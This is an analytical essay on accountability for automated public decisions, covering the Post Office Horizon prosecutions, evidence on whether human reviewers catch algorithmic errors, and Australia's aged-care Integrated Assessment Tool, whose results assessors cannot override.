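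The law of evidence made these cases hard to defend. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because proving this was burdensome for ordinary, reliable machines. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster could see that the figures were wrong but not why, because Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the log of known errors. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who represented himself, lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £25,000. The court also ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

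In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

More logging alone would not have prevented this, because many of the necessary records existed but the people accused could not get them, and the courts did not require the Post Office to prove that its system worked. A hash chain would not have exposed the bugs, because it would have sealed the false balances along with the true ones. It might have made insertions by Fujitsu's staff easier to trace, but only if the system had recorded who really made each one.

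There is still a case for some presumption, because it would be wasteful to call a software expert every time a council relied on the clock in a parking machine. A more proportionate rule would require whoever relies on a contested record to disclose the known errors, the software version and a list of the people who could change entries. The court could then decide whether to apply the presumption. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption.

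### Privacy, storage and the time to read it all

Storing the record of a decision is usually cheap. A three-minute call recorded at 64 kilobits a second takes up 1.44 megabytes, so 10,000 calls need about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, but the deployer needs only one copy of each version, not one for each decision. Video takes up more space than audio. Storage becomes a serious problem mainly when someone tries to capture everything that happens on a computer, which Cobbe and colleagues regard as often impractical.

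Privacy is a more serious concern. A recording of an emergency call may reveal an illness, an address and a family quarrel in the background. Cobbe and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability may also attract police and surveillance agencies, and that a leak would most harm people who are already vulnerable. They recommend strong access controls and a log of everybody who opens a record. The Auditor General of Ontario gives an example from a hospital where, in 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

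Detailed logs also expose the people who work with the system to scrutiny. If managers use the logs to discipline dispatchers for slow reactions, dispatchers may start to write reasons that protect themselves, which would make the logs less useful for finding out what went wrong.

Data-protection law requires organisations to delete personal data that they no longer need, but a hash chain is designed to reveal missing or altered entries. A service can meet both requirements if it keeps only commitments in the chain and stores the personal data elsewhere. It can then delete a recording, and the secret value that would open its commitment, without breaking the chain. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a more elaborate system on similar principles, with private contents, public audits, protection against back-dating and "accountable deletion".

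How long to keep a record depends on how long people have to complain. An ambulance service can't tell which calls will end up in court, so it can't safely keep records of only the important ones. It could keep the full log and audio of every call until the time limit for claims has passed, then delete all but a small random sample. For most of that period, only an investigator with a documented reason would need to listen to the recordings.

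## Do human reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Human reviewers are supposed to stop a wrong decision before it does harm. Green doubts that they can do this reliably, while the laws he criticises mostly assume that they can. Experiments and field studies partly support both views. Reviewers correct many of a system's errors, but they also accept some that they would have avoided without its help, and they sometimes replace a right result with a wrong one.

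Average accuracy combines the errors reviewers fix with the errors they introduce. Two separate rates are more informative: the share of the system's wrong results that reviewers correct, and the share of its right results that they change to wrong ones.

### Doctors reading scans with AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists saw an AI model's predictions for some cases. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the model lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own. For example, a shadow on an X-ray might raise the odds of a disease from even to two to one. If the model also gives odds of two to one because of the same shadow, a radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent will count the shadow twice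 and conclude that the odds are four to one.

In an earlier experiment, clinicians working with AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. For *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 MRI scans of knees. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI help and once without, in random order and with a 14-day break between readings. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right in about 91% of the readings.

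The clinicians still made 290 errors with AI help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly without the AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to automation bias. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 readings, which divide as follows:

| Clinician without AI | Clinician shown a wrong AI diagnosis | Share of all readings |
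|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

When the AI was wrong, the clinicians gave the right answer about 67% of the time (6.1 ÷ 9.1), compared with about 77% on the same scans without the AI. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but most clinicians who knew the answer kept to it.

The 45.5% figure may overstate the AI's influence. In the third row, clinicians who had been wrong on their own got the scan right even though the AI was wrong too. They probably changed their minds for reasons other than the AI's answer, such as looking more carefully the second time. Some of the 132 changes from right to wrong probably had similar causes.

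The clinicians spoiled less than 1% of the AI's right answers. That matters because a system usually gives far more right answers than wrong ones. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *s* of its right results, they improve its accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

In the knee experiment, the gain was about 6.1 percentage points and the loss about 0.6. If the AI had been wrong only 1% of the time and the clinicians' two rates had stayed the same, the gain and the loss would both have been about 0.7 points, roughly cancelling out. Review of a very accurate system therefore helps only if reviewers are very reluctant to overrule it, or if the errors they catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

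A German experiment with mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, had a more worrying result. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes how radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. According to HealthITAnalytics, the accuracy of experienced radiologists fell from about 82% to 45.5% when the suggested rating was wrong (45.5% is also the figure in the knee study, by coincidence). Less experienced radiologists did even worse. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the 82% includes cases in which a correct suggestion helped.

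The clinicians in the knee experiment may have resisted wrong advice better because they could read the patient's medical history and physical examination results. They also saw how confident the AI was in each diagnosis.

### Bail judges in an American city

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know who was right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The study covers a US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm gave the judges a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant, and they were free to ignore both.

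Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. There was some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to striking events.

This is strong evidence against assuming that experienced officials override wisely, but it has limits. The study measured success by whether defendants committed misconduct before trial. A judge might knowingly accept a slightly higher risk to avoid separating a mother from her newborn, and the study would count that as a poor decision if the mother missed her court date. The study also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, since this could not be observed.

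### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. For more than a year, the fault made the software read some facts about families as zero, so some scores were wrong.

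*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that the software had underrated, but around 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones, compared with 15% of the rest, so staff were not just being cautious.

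The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report. Even so, they investigated only 66% of all flagged reports, and 57% of those the software had flagged by mistake.

A second analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) accounted for the fault not affecting families at random. Underrated families may have been riskier in ways that even the corrected score did not show. The analysis still found that staff mostly avoided overlooking them. But staff seemed more likely to investigate wrongly flagged reports than similar reports without a flag, and investigation less often led to help for the family. There were only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so chance alone could move a percentage by about 15 points in either direction.

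Staff also reduced a racial gap in investigations. Selecting the same number of reports by the software's score alone would have meant investigating 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. Staff who used the software investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of nine percentage points, which was the same as before the county introduced the software.

The study can't show what share of all dangerous cases the staff caught. No social worker visited the families in the reports that staff dropped, so nobody knows how many of those children were in danger. Most of the errors in the scores were also small. Still, the staff noticed many errors without being warned about them, which is what lawmakers hope for when they require human oversight.

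### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Reviewers can also ignore a system that is right. In Copenhagen, software checked emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* summarises an earlier test on 108,607 recorded calls, in which the software recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognised 72.5%. The software typically took 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers, but only 20.9% of its alerts were right.

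*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of 5,242 calls in which machine-learning software suspected a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half of the calls. They recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%). The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be chance, but the uncertainty is about four points either way, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

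*Machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, shows that the trial covered only calls that the software had flagged. The cardiac arrests in these calls were probably easier for people to recognise too, which would explain why dispatchers without alerts did so much better than in the earlier test. The software could therefore add little. Dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests despite the alert. If four in five alerts are false, dispatchers may understandably learn to discount them.

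The trial was not designed to test whether dispatchers catch the cardiac arrests that the software misses. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), a review of research on how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, found no other randomised trial.

### Why some reviewers do better than others

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of such research, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So people and software together can outperform either alone, which is the most demanding aim in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but they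 typically don't.

This is a problem for human oversight because an agency often buys a system for being more accurate than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge when the system is wrong. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a few disasters.

Whether reviewers catch wrong decisions probably depends most on whether they have independent information. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could see the true history even when the software showed a zero. The more successful bail judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked, and Agarwal and colleagues found that such facts helped radiologists, while AI predictions did not. But most bail judges also had information beyond the score and still did badly, so extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell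 which facts matter.

Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. The clinicians in the knee experiment spent an average of 14 seconds on a scan without AI and 9.4 seconds with it. Those without training in sports medicine cut their time almost in half. This speed is attractive for a busy hospital, but doctors may miss AI errors that they would have noticed with more time.

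People also need to find out when they were wrong. A bail judge may learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but never learns whether a jailed one would have. A judge could therefore jail too many people for 20 years without any sign of it. None of these studies tested whether better feedback improves overrides, but the lack of feedback is a plausible reason why experience alone did not make the judges good at overriding.

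Making it harder or riskier to disagree with a recommendation can change reviewers' decisions without changing their view of the facts. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistake if an algorithm recommended it. The supervisor's approval in Allegheny County may have had a similar effect, by making it easier to investigate a wrongly flagged family than to argue for leaving it alone.

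Holding reviewers more accountable has had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues mention an experiment in which it reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election. Public pressure seems to have made them more afraid of one kind of mistake without making them better at spotting mistakes.

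Finally, reviewers may catch more errors if they form an opinion before seeing the system's. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline staff had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and ask whether staff hired later would be as good at noticing errors. An agency that stops training people to decide without a score could gradually lose this ability as experienced staff retire.

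These explanations are partly guesswork. The hotline staff had independent information, time and previous practice all at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Reviewing only the flagged reports

Reviewers can correct only the decisions they see. In the earlier example, the system flags 585 of 10,000 hazard reports, 90 of them correctly, and misses ten real hazards. A team that reviews only the flagged reports can remove false alarms but cannot find any of the ten missed hazards.

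The team may even add to them, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag turns a caught hazard into a missed one. Suppose reviewers judge 90% of real dangers and 90% of false alarms correctly:

| | Before review | After a perfect review | After a 90% accurate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 495 | 0 | about 50 |
| Missed hazards | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

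The 90% accurate review cuts total errors by more than four-fifths but nearly doubles the number of missed hazards. An agency that reported only overall accuracy would consider the review a great success.

Such a review still saves inspectors time and spares some people an unnecessary investigation, but it protects people from false accusations much better than from danger. Staff in Allegheny County handled every call, whatever its score, so they could catch cases that had been scored too low.

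Someone has to read unflagged reports to find the hazards the system missed. At three minutes per report, a random search would take about 47 hours for every hazard found, even if the reviewer recognised each one immediately. If the system scores reports, starting with those just below the flagging threshold is usually more efficient. This will not find hazards that the system scored very low, perhaps because the caller used an unusual word for gas. A small random sample is still useful for finding those, as are sources outside the system, such as hospital records of injuries at sites it classed as safe.

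### What has worked against automation bias

Warning people is the easiest remedy, but it was not enough in the knee experiment. Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses beforehand and told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Wrong advice still misled them most often when the AI's confidence was low. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them. Managers will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they defer too much to a system.

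In one randomised experiment, explaining an AI model's advice also did not clearly help clinicians avoid its errors. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises the experiment, in which doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Each clinician saw nine cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and some of those also saw an image meant to show which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Other kinds of explanation might work better, but an agency shouldn't count on them without testing them.

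A more promising idea is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the clinicians had not seen the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans (8%) on which it was most likely to do harm. The AI would have led clinicians to change 77 right diagnoses to wrong ones, down from 132, and to correct 806 errors, down from 833. Total errors would have dropped by 8.6%. This simulation used the same readings to choose the scans and to measure the benefit, so the real effect would probably be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar approach, partly because medical AI can be less accurate for some groups of patients.

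Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine their own judgement with the AI's predictions, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. If that also holds for public agencies, asking staff to review every automated decision would be one of the less effective ways to use them. It might not hold for an agency whose staff have much more information about each case than the software does.

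Another option is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of such experiments as mixed. The method also loses most of the time savings expected from the system, and a reviewer may still change a right answer after seeing the system's. But it leaves a record of the reviewer's first decision, so it is possible to count how often she changed her mind after seeing the system's answer and to check whether she should have.

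In a blind second reading, a second person decides without knowing the first decision. The closest evidence comes from breast screening. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blind and non-blind second readings of mammograms by radiologists in the Netherlands. The radiologists found a larger share of cancers when the second reading was blind, but they also called back more women for further tests. Both readers were human, so the study supports independent second readings in general but does not show how well people check software.

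People also overlook things they rarely encounter, and planted errors address this problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. To counter this problem, airports insert images of fictional weapons into real luggage scans and tell the screener afterwards. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets managers measure how many weapons the screeners miss.

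An agency could similarly mix some wrong results into a reviewer's work. The errors would have to be as subtle as real ones, unlike the obvious ones that police departments can plant in AI-written reports. The agency would also need a reliable way to remove any that the reviewer missed, or somebody could lose home care because of a planted error. There is much less evidence about planted errors in this kind of work than in airport screening.

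### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most of the disagreement is about how often reviewers correct wrong results and spoil right ones under working conditions. An agency could measure both by giving its own staff closed cases, whose right answers are now known, among their normal work. Reviewers would see a right result, a wrong result or none, chosen at random. Some would have to decide before seeing the result, and some would have twice as long for each case. Errors would not harm anyone because the cases are closed.

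About 100 wrong results would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share of them reviewers correct. If the system were wrong once in 100 cases, the agency would need 10,000 cases to get that many without planting any. It could instead plant 100 errors among 2,000 cases, but the luggage experiment suggests that reviewers notice a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the result would overstate the share they normally correct. The agency could adjust for this by running part of the experiment at a lower error rate. The experiment should also run for several months, since reviewers are likely to be unusually careful when a new check begins.

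If reviewers corrected most of the serious errors and overturned few correct decisions, Green's factual objection would fail for that agency. If they corrected few errors, or overturned as many correct decisions as they fixed wrong ones, the agency could no longer defend its reviewers on grounds of accuracy. It might still want them so that somebody answers for each decision and listens to the person affected, but the job would then involve more time talking to applicants and less confirming scores.

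## What happened when Australian assessors could not overrule an algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much home care the Australian government will pay for an older person to receive. An assessor may spend up to three hours asking the person about daily life, but can't change the program's result, even if it looks plainly wrong. A year later, outsiders know a good deal about how officials ran the system, but very little about whether it gives people the right amount of care.

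### From an interview to a funding level

The tool places people at one of eight funding levels in Support at Home, a national programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, help with washing and similar services so that older people can stay in their own homes. From November 2025 the levels ranged from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care. The government adjusts the amounts every July. Someone placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, as Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports.

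An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The assessor interviews the older person, by phone in about 24% of cases, and enters the answers. Where relevant, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinical tests, for example of memory or mobility.
2. An algorithm calculates the funding level. It considers what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make life harder for them than for others in a similar position.
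3. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.
4. The assessor writes a support plan that fits the funding.
5. An assessment delegate, who formally makes the decision, approves the level.

*FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law, explains how the law limits what the delegate can approve. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 gives the delegate the decision but requires them to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The department interprets section 81-10 of those rules as allowing only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces.

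At a Senate hearing in April 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* quotes her as saying that the assessor decides "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Of the four powers described earlier, staff have the power to correct inputs but not to override results. Delegates have 42 days to request a correction if they find an error. An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it.

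Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Atkinson said the notes help assessors write the support plan. In the earlier example, the assessor could record in the notes that the daughter is about to move abroad and mention it in the plan, but neither would increase the budget. The algorithm takes existing help into account, so the help the daughter gives now might lower the level.

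All of this can happen without advanced AI. The department describes the algorithm as "guided by a set of rules", and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* also calls it rules-based. To handle compounding factors, it uses regression equations, which are formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of past cases. In October 2025, a department official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also noted that the Aged Care Rules did not contain the regression equations. An expert could probably have checked the calculation in an afternoon if the department had published it.

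### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had been able to override the tool during its development. They had this option in a small 2022 trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which they interviewed actors playing older people. From April 2023, the department ran a three-month national trial that collected 22,002 assessments of real older people.

The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the data from the national trial. Taylor Fry did not examine the algorithm. In its report, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released, the firm wrote that it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. In its review, the firm considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its remit did not include assessing whether the system would be good enough to work without that person.

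Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of this much later. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* dates the explicit ban to between May and 1 November 2025. In mid-October, officials were still emailing about how to word the guidance on overrides.

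On 31 October, the day before the programme began, the department released a new edition of its assessment manual. In talking points for calls to assessment organisations that day, it said that overrides were "now limited" to short-term services, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors were not to use them to move somebody from level 3 to level 4, for example. The word "now" suggests that the earlier guidance was more permissive, although the department called the change a clarification.

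The override function remained in the software. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) still has a section on "Overriding the IAT Recommendation". Assessors who use the function must give a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and work in a "supportive and educational" way with organisations whose staff used them against the guidance. A change in the law could therefore restore assessors' power to override without new software.

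### The government's reasons

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate that "the old system wasn't working". He said assessors had so much discretion that people with similar needs received very different amounts of help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the old home-care packages were approved at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also said that some people received more than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up in the old programme.

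The regional gap is a good reason to suspect inconsistency. Some regions have older or sicker populations, but the difference would have to be very large to explain 60% against 20–25%. The department could have measured inconsistency directly by giving the same files to assessors in different states, as the investment firm did with its analysts, but Pugh cited no such test.

Unspent money is much weaker evidence that people had been given too much, because they may have been unable to find a nurse or a cleaner. The government gave a similar explanation when money went unspent again in 2025–26, mostly under the new system. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that an MP accused the government of underspending by A$1.4 billion, and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed care providers' limited capacity.

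The algorithm also makes decisions consistent only after assessors have entered their answers. Two assessors may judge differently how well the same man copes with stairs, especially if one visits him and the other phones, and the algorithm will then work from different answers. Pugh acknowledged that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". The department also did not reassess people who already had home-care packages when they moved to Support at Home, because it considered reassessment impractical. Two people with the same needs can therefore still get different amounts because one applied before November 2025.

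Ministers have mostly defended the system by pointing to the assessors' role. In February 2026, Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). His statement was accurate, but the MP who questioned him had complained that clinicians could not override the result. When a radio interviewer later asked Rae whether a human could override it, he talked about data collection and appeals, then said that "an algorithm is just a process" (HelloCare, 2026).

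### Objections from people who know the tool

Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, compared the system to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the law requires aged care officials to accept the algorithm's result. The two are more alike in that people have to contest a calculation they cannot see.

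The most serious technical criticism comes from the article in the Hindustan Times, which argues that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record what care they receive and then see how well they do. There is no public evidence that anybody did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support each person would need. If so, the algorithm imitates expert opinion, and its developers never had independent outcomes against which to test the algorithm or the experts. The formulas that beat experts in the older research on prediction were tested against such outcomes, for example students' grades.

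The same article argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. This is less convincing, because random errors in separate measurements partly cancel out when a formula adds them up. Small errors can still matter to somebody near the border between two levels. Consistent errors would be worse, such as a test regularly underestimating the needs of people with early dementia.

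The trial data give some reason to worry about uncommon problems. Taylor Fry found that fewer than 3% of participants, or under 660 people, had completed each of the depression test and the two incontinence tests, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. In the first half of the trial, assessors also rarely used the cognition tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, until the department reminded them. Yet when the department prepared an answer on whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, it said they could not and recommended culturally appropriate tests instead.

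The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices among the problems that too often speed up older people's decline, but it does not estimate the tool's effect separately. In April, Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), they called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

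### Why 59% is not the error rate

The news site Aged Care Guide reports that people had made 989 requests for review under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
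| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of the 224 they ruled on. Critics could reasonably ask why an agency should forbid overrides when its own reviewers change most of the decisions they examine. However, the 59% figure should not be read as the tool's error rate.

Most people who ask for a review presumably believe that their level is too low, so they are not typical applicants. If the system made 100,000 decisions in the same period, a plausible number given that the department counted over 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.13% of them. That would be an equally poor estimate of the error rate, because many people with a wrong result never ask for a review. They may be too ill, miss the 28-day deadline or not know how the tool reached its result. Hardly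 anybody would complain about receiving too much, so the review figures do not measure the overpayments that worried the government.

A changed decision doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm was wrong either. The assessor may have entered a wrong answer, or the family may have supplied new medical evidence. The department's figures cover reviews of assessment organisations' decisions, which can concern matters other than the funding level. An affirmed decision may still be a bad one. If reviewers have to follow the same rules as delegates, they can correct a wrong answer, but they can't raise a level that the algorithm calculated correctly from accurate answers.

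The share of reviews that changed a decision also depends heavily on the denominator. The 59% excludes the many requests that ended without a ruling. At the April hearing, officials said that 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%, had led to a different decision. By June the comparable figure was 22%. If officials counted in the same way both times, about a quarter of the reviews finalised in between changed the decision.

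Over about seven months, people requested reviews at roughly ten times the monthly rate of 2024–25. The new decisions may be worse, or publicity may have encouraged people to complain. Disagreements that assessors used to settle during home visits may also now have to go to the department.

### What the Ombudsman found

In a 104-page report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He also said the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it created, and might still not understand them.

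EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) details the findings on secrecy. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries lead to a result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The official who had called it the opposite a year earlier meant that the mathematics was simple enough to examine. Anderson meant that people outside the department could not examine it, so the two descriptions do not really conflict.

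Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The official seems to discuss this recommendation in the October 2025 email, so the department apparently knew of it before the launch. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

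The Ombudsman's findings on testing also weaken the government's case. The department had told him about 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises the Guardian's report, adds that the department held no meaningful consultation on the current model. The department's figures show that many people had answered the questions, but not that anybody had tested the effect of letting the answers alone decide the funding.

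Anderson also criticised the human side of the system. The department did not enforce its contractors' quality-control duties or check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. This matters even to supporters of the algorithm, because the system depends on accurate answers. Contractors carry out the assessments under five-year deals worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system* by the national audit office (ANAO), which lists the system as a possible subject for an audit. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the department also made too little use of complaints to find faults.

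One of those complaints came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. She had substantial needs, but her priority category meant she would wait ten to eleven months. By then, a person with such a disease may need much more help than when the assessor visited. More than 106,000 Australians were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, so an error in the priority category can do as much harm as an error in the funding level.

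The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong one. Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but complaints can show only that bad results occur, not how often. His criticisms of the department's administration would stand even if the algorithm were more accurate than the assessors, and better administration would not fix an inaccurate algorithm.

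One of Anderson's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also calls for an independent clinical evaluation, a review of the legislation and of the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. An ombudsman can only recommend such changes. The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

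### Published rules and a narrower way out

The government had begun making changes before the report appeared. On 6 October 2026, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce real results. That would be simple to test. With the consent of a few hundred applicants, an expert could apply the published rules to their recorded answers and compare each result with the level the applicant received. A perfect match would show that the department had published everything that mattered, but not that the levels were right.

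In July, the government had announced that assessors could refer results to the department if they thought them wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October, the government announced another way to review decisions in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to make available in January 2027. An independent review will examine how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and the government plans to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027.

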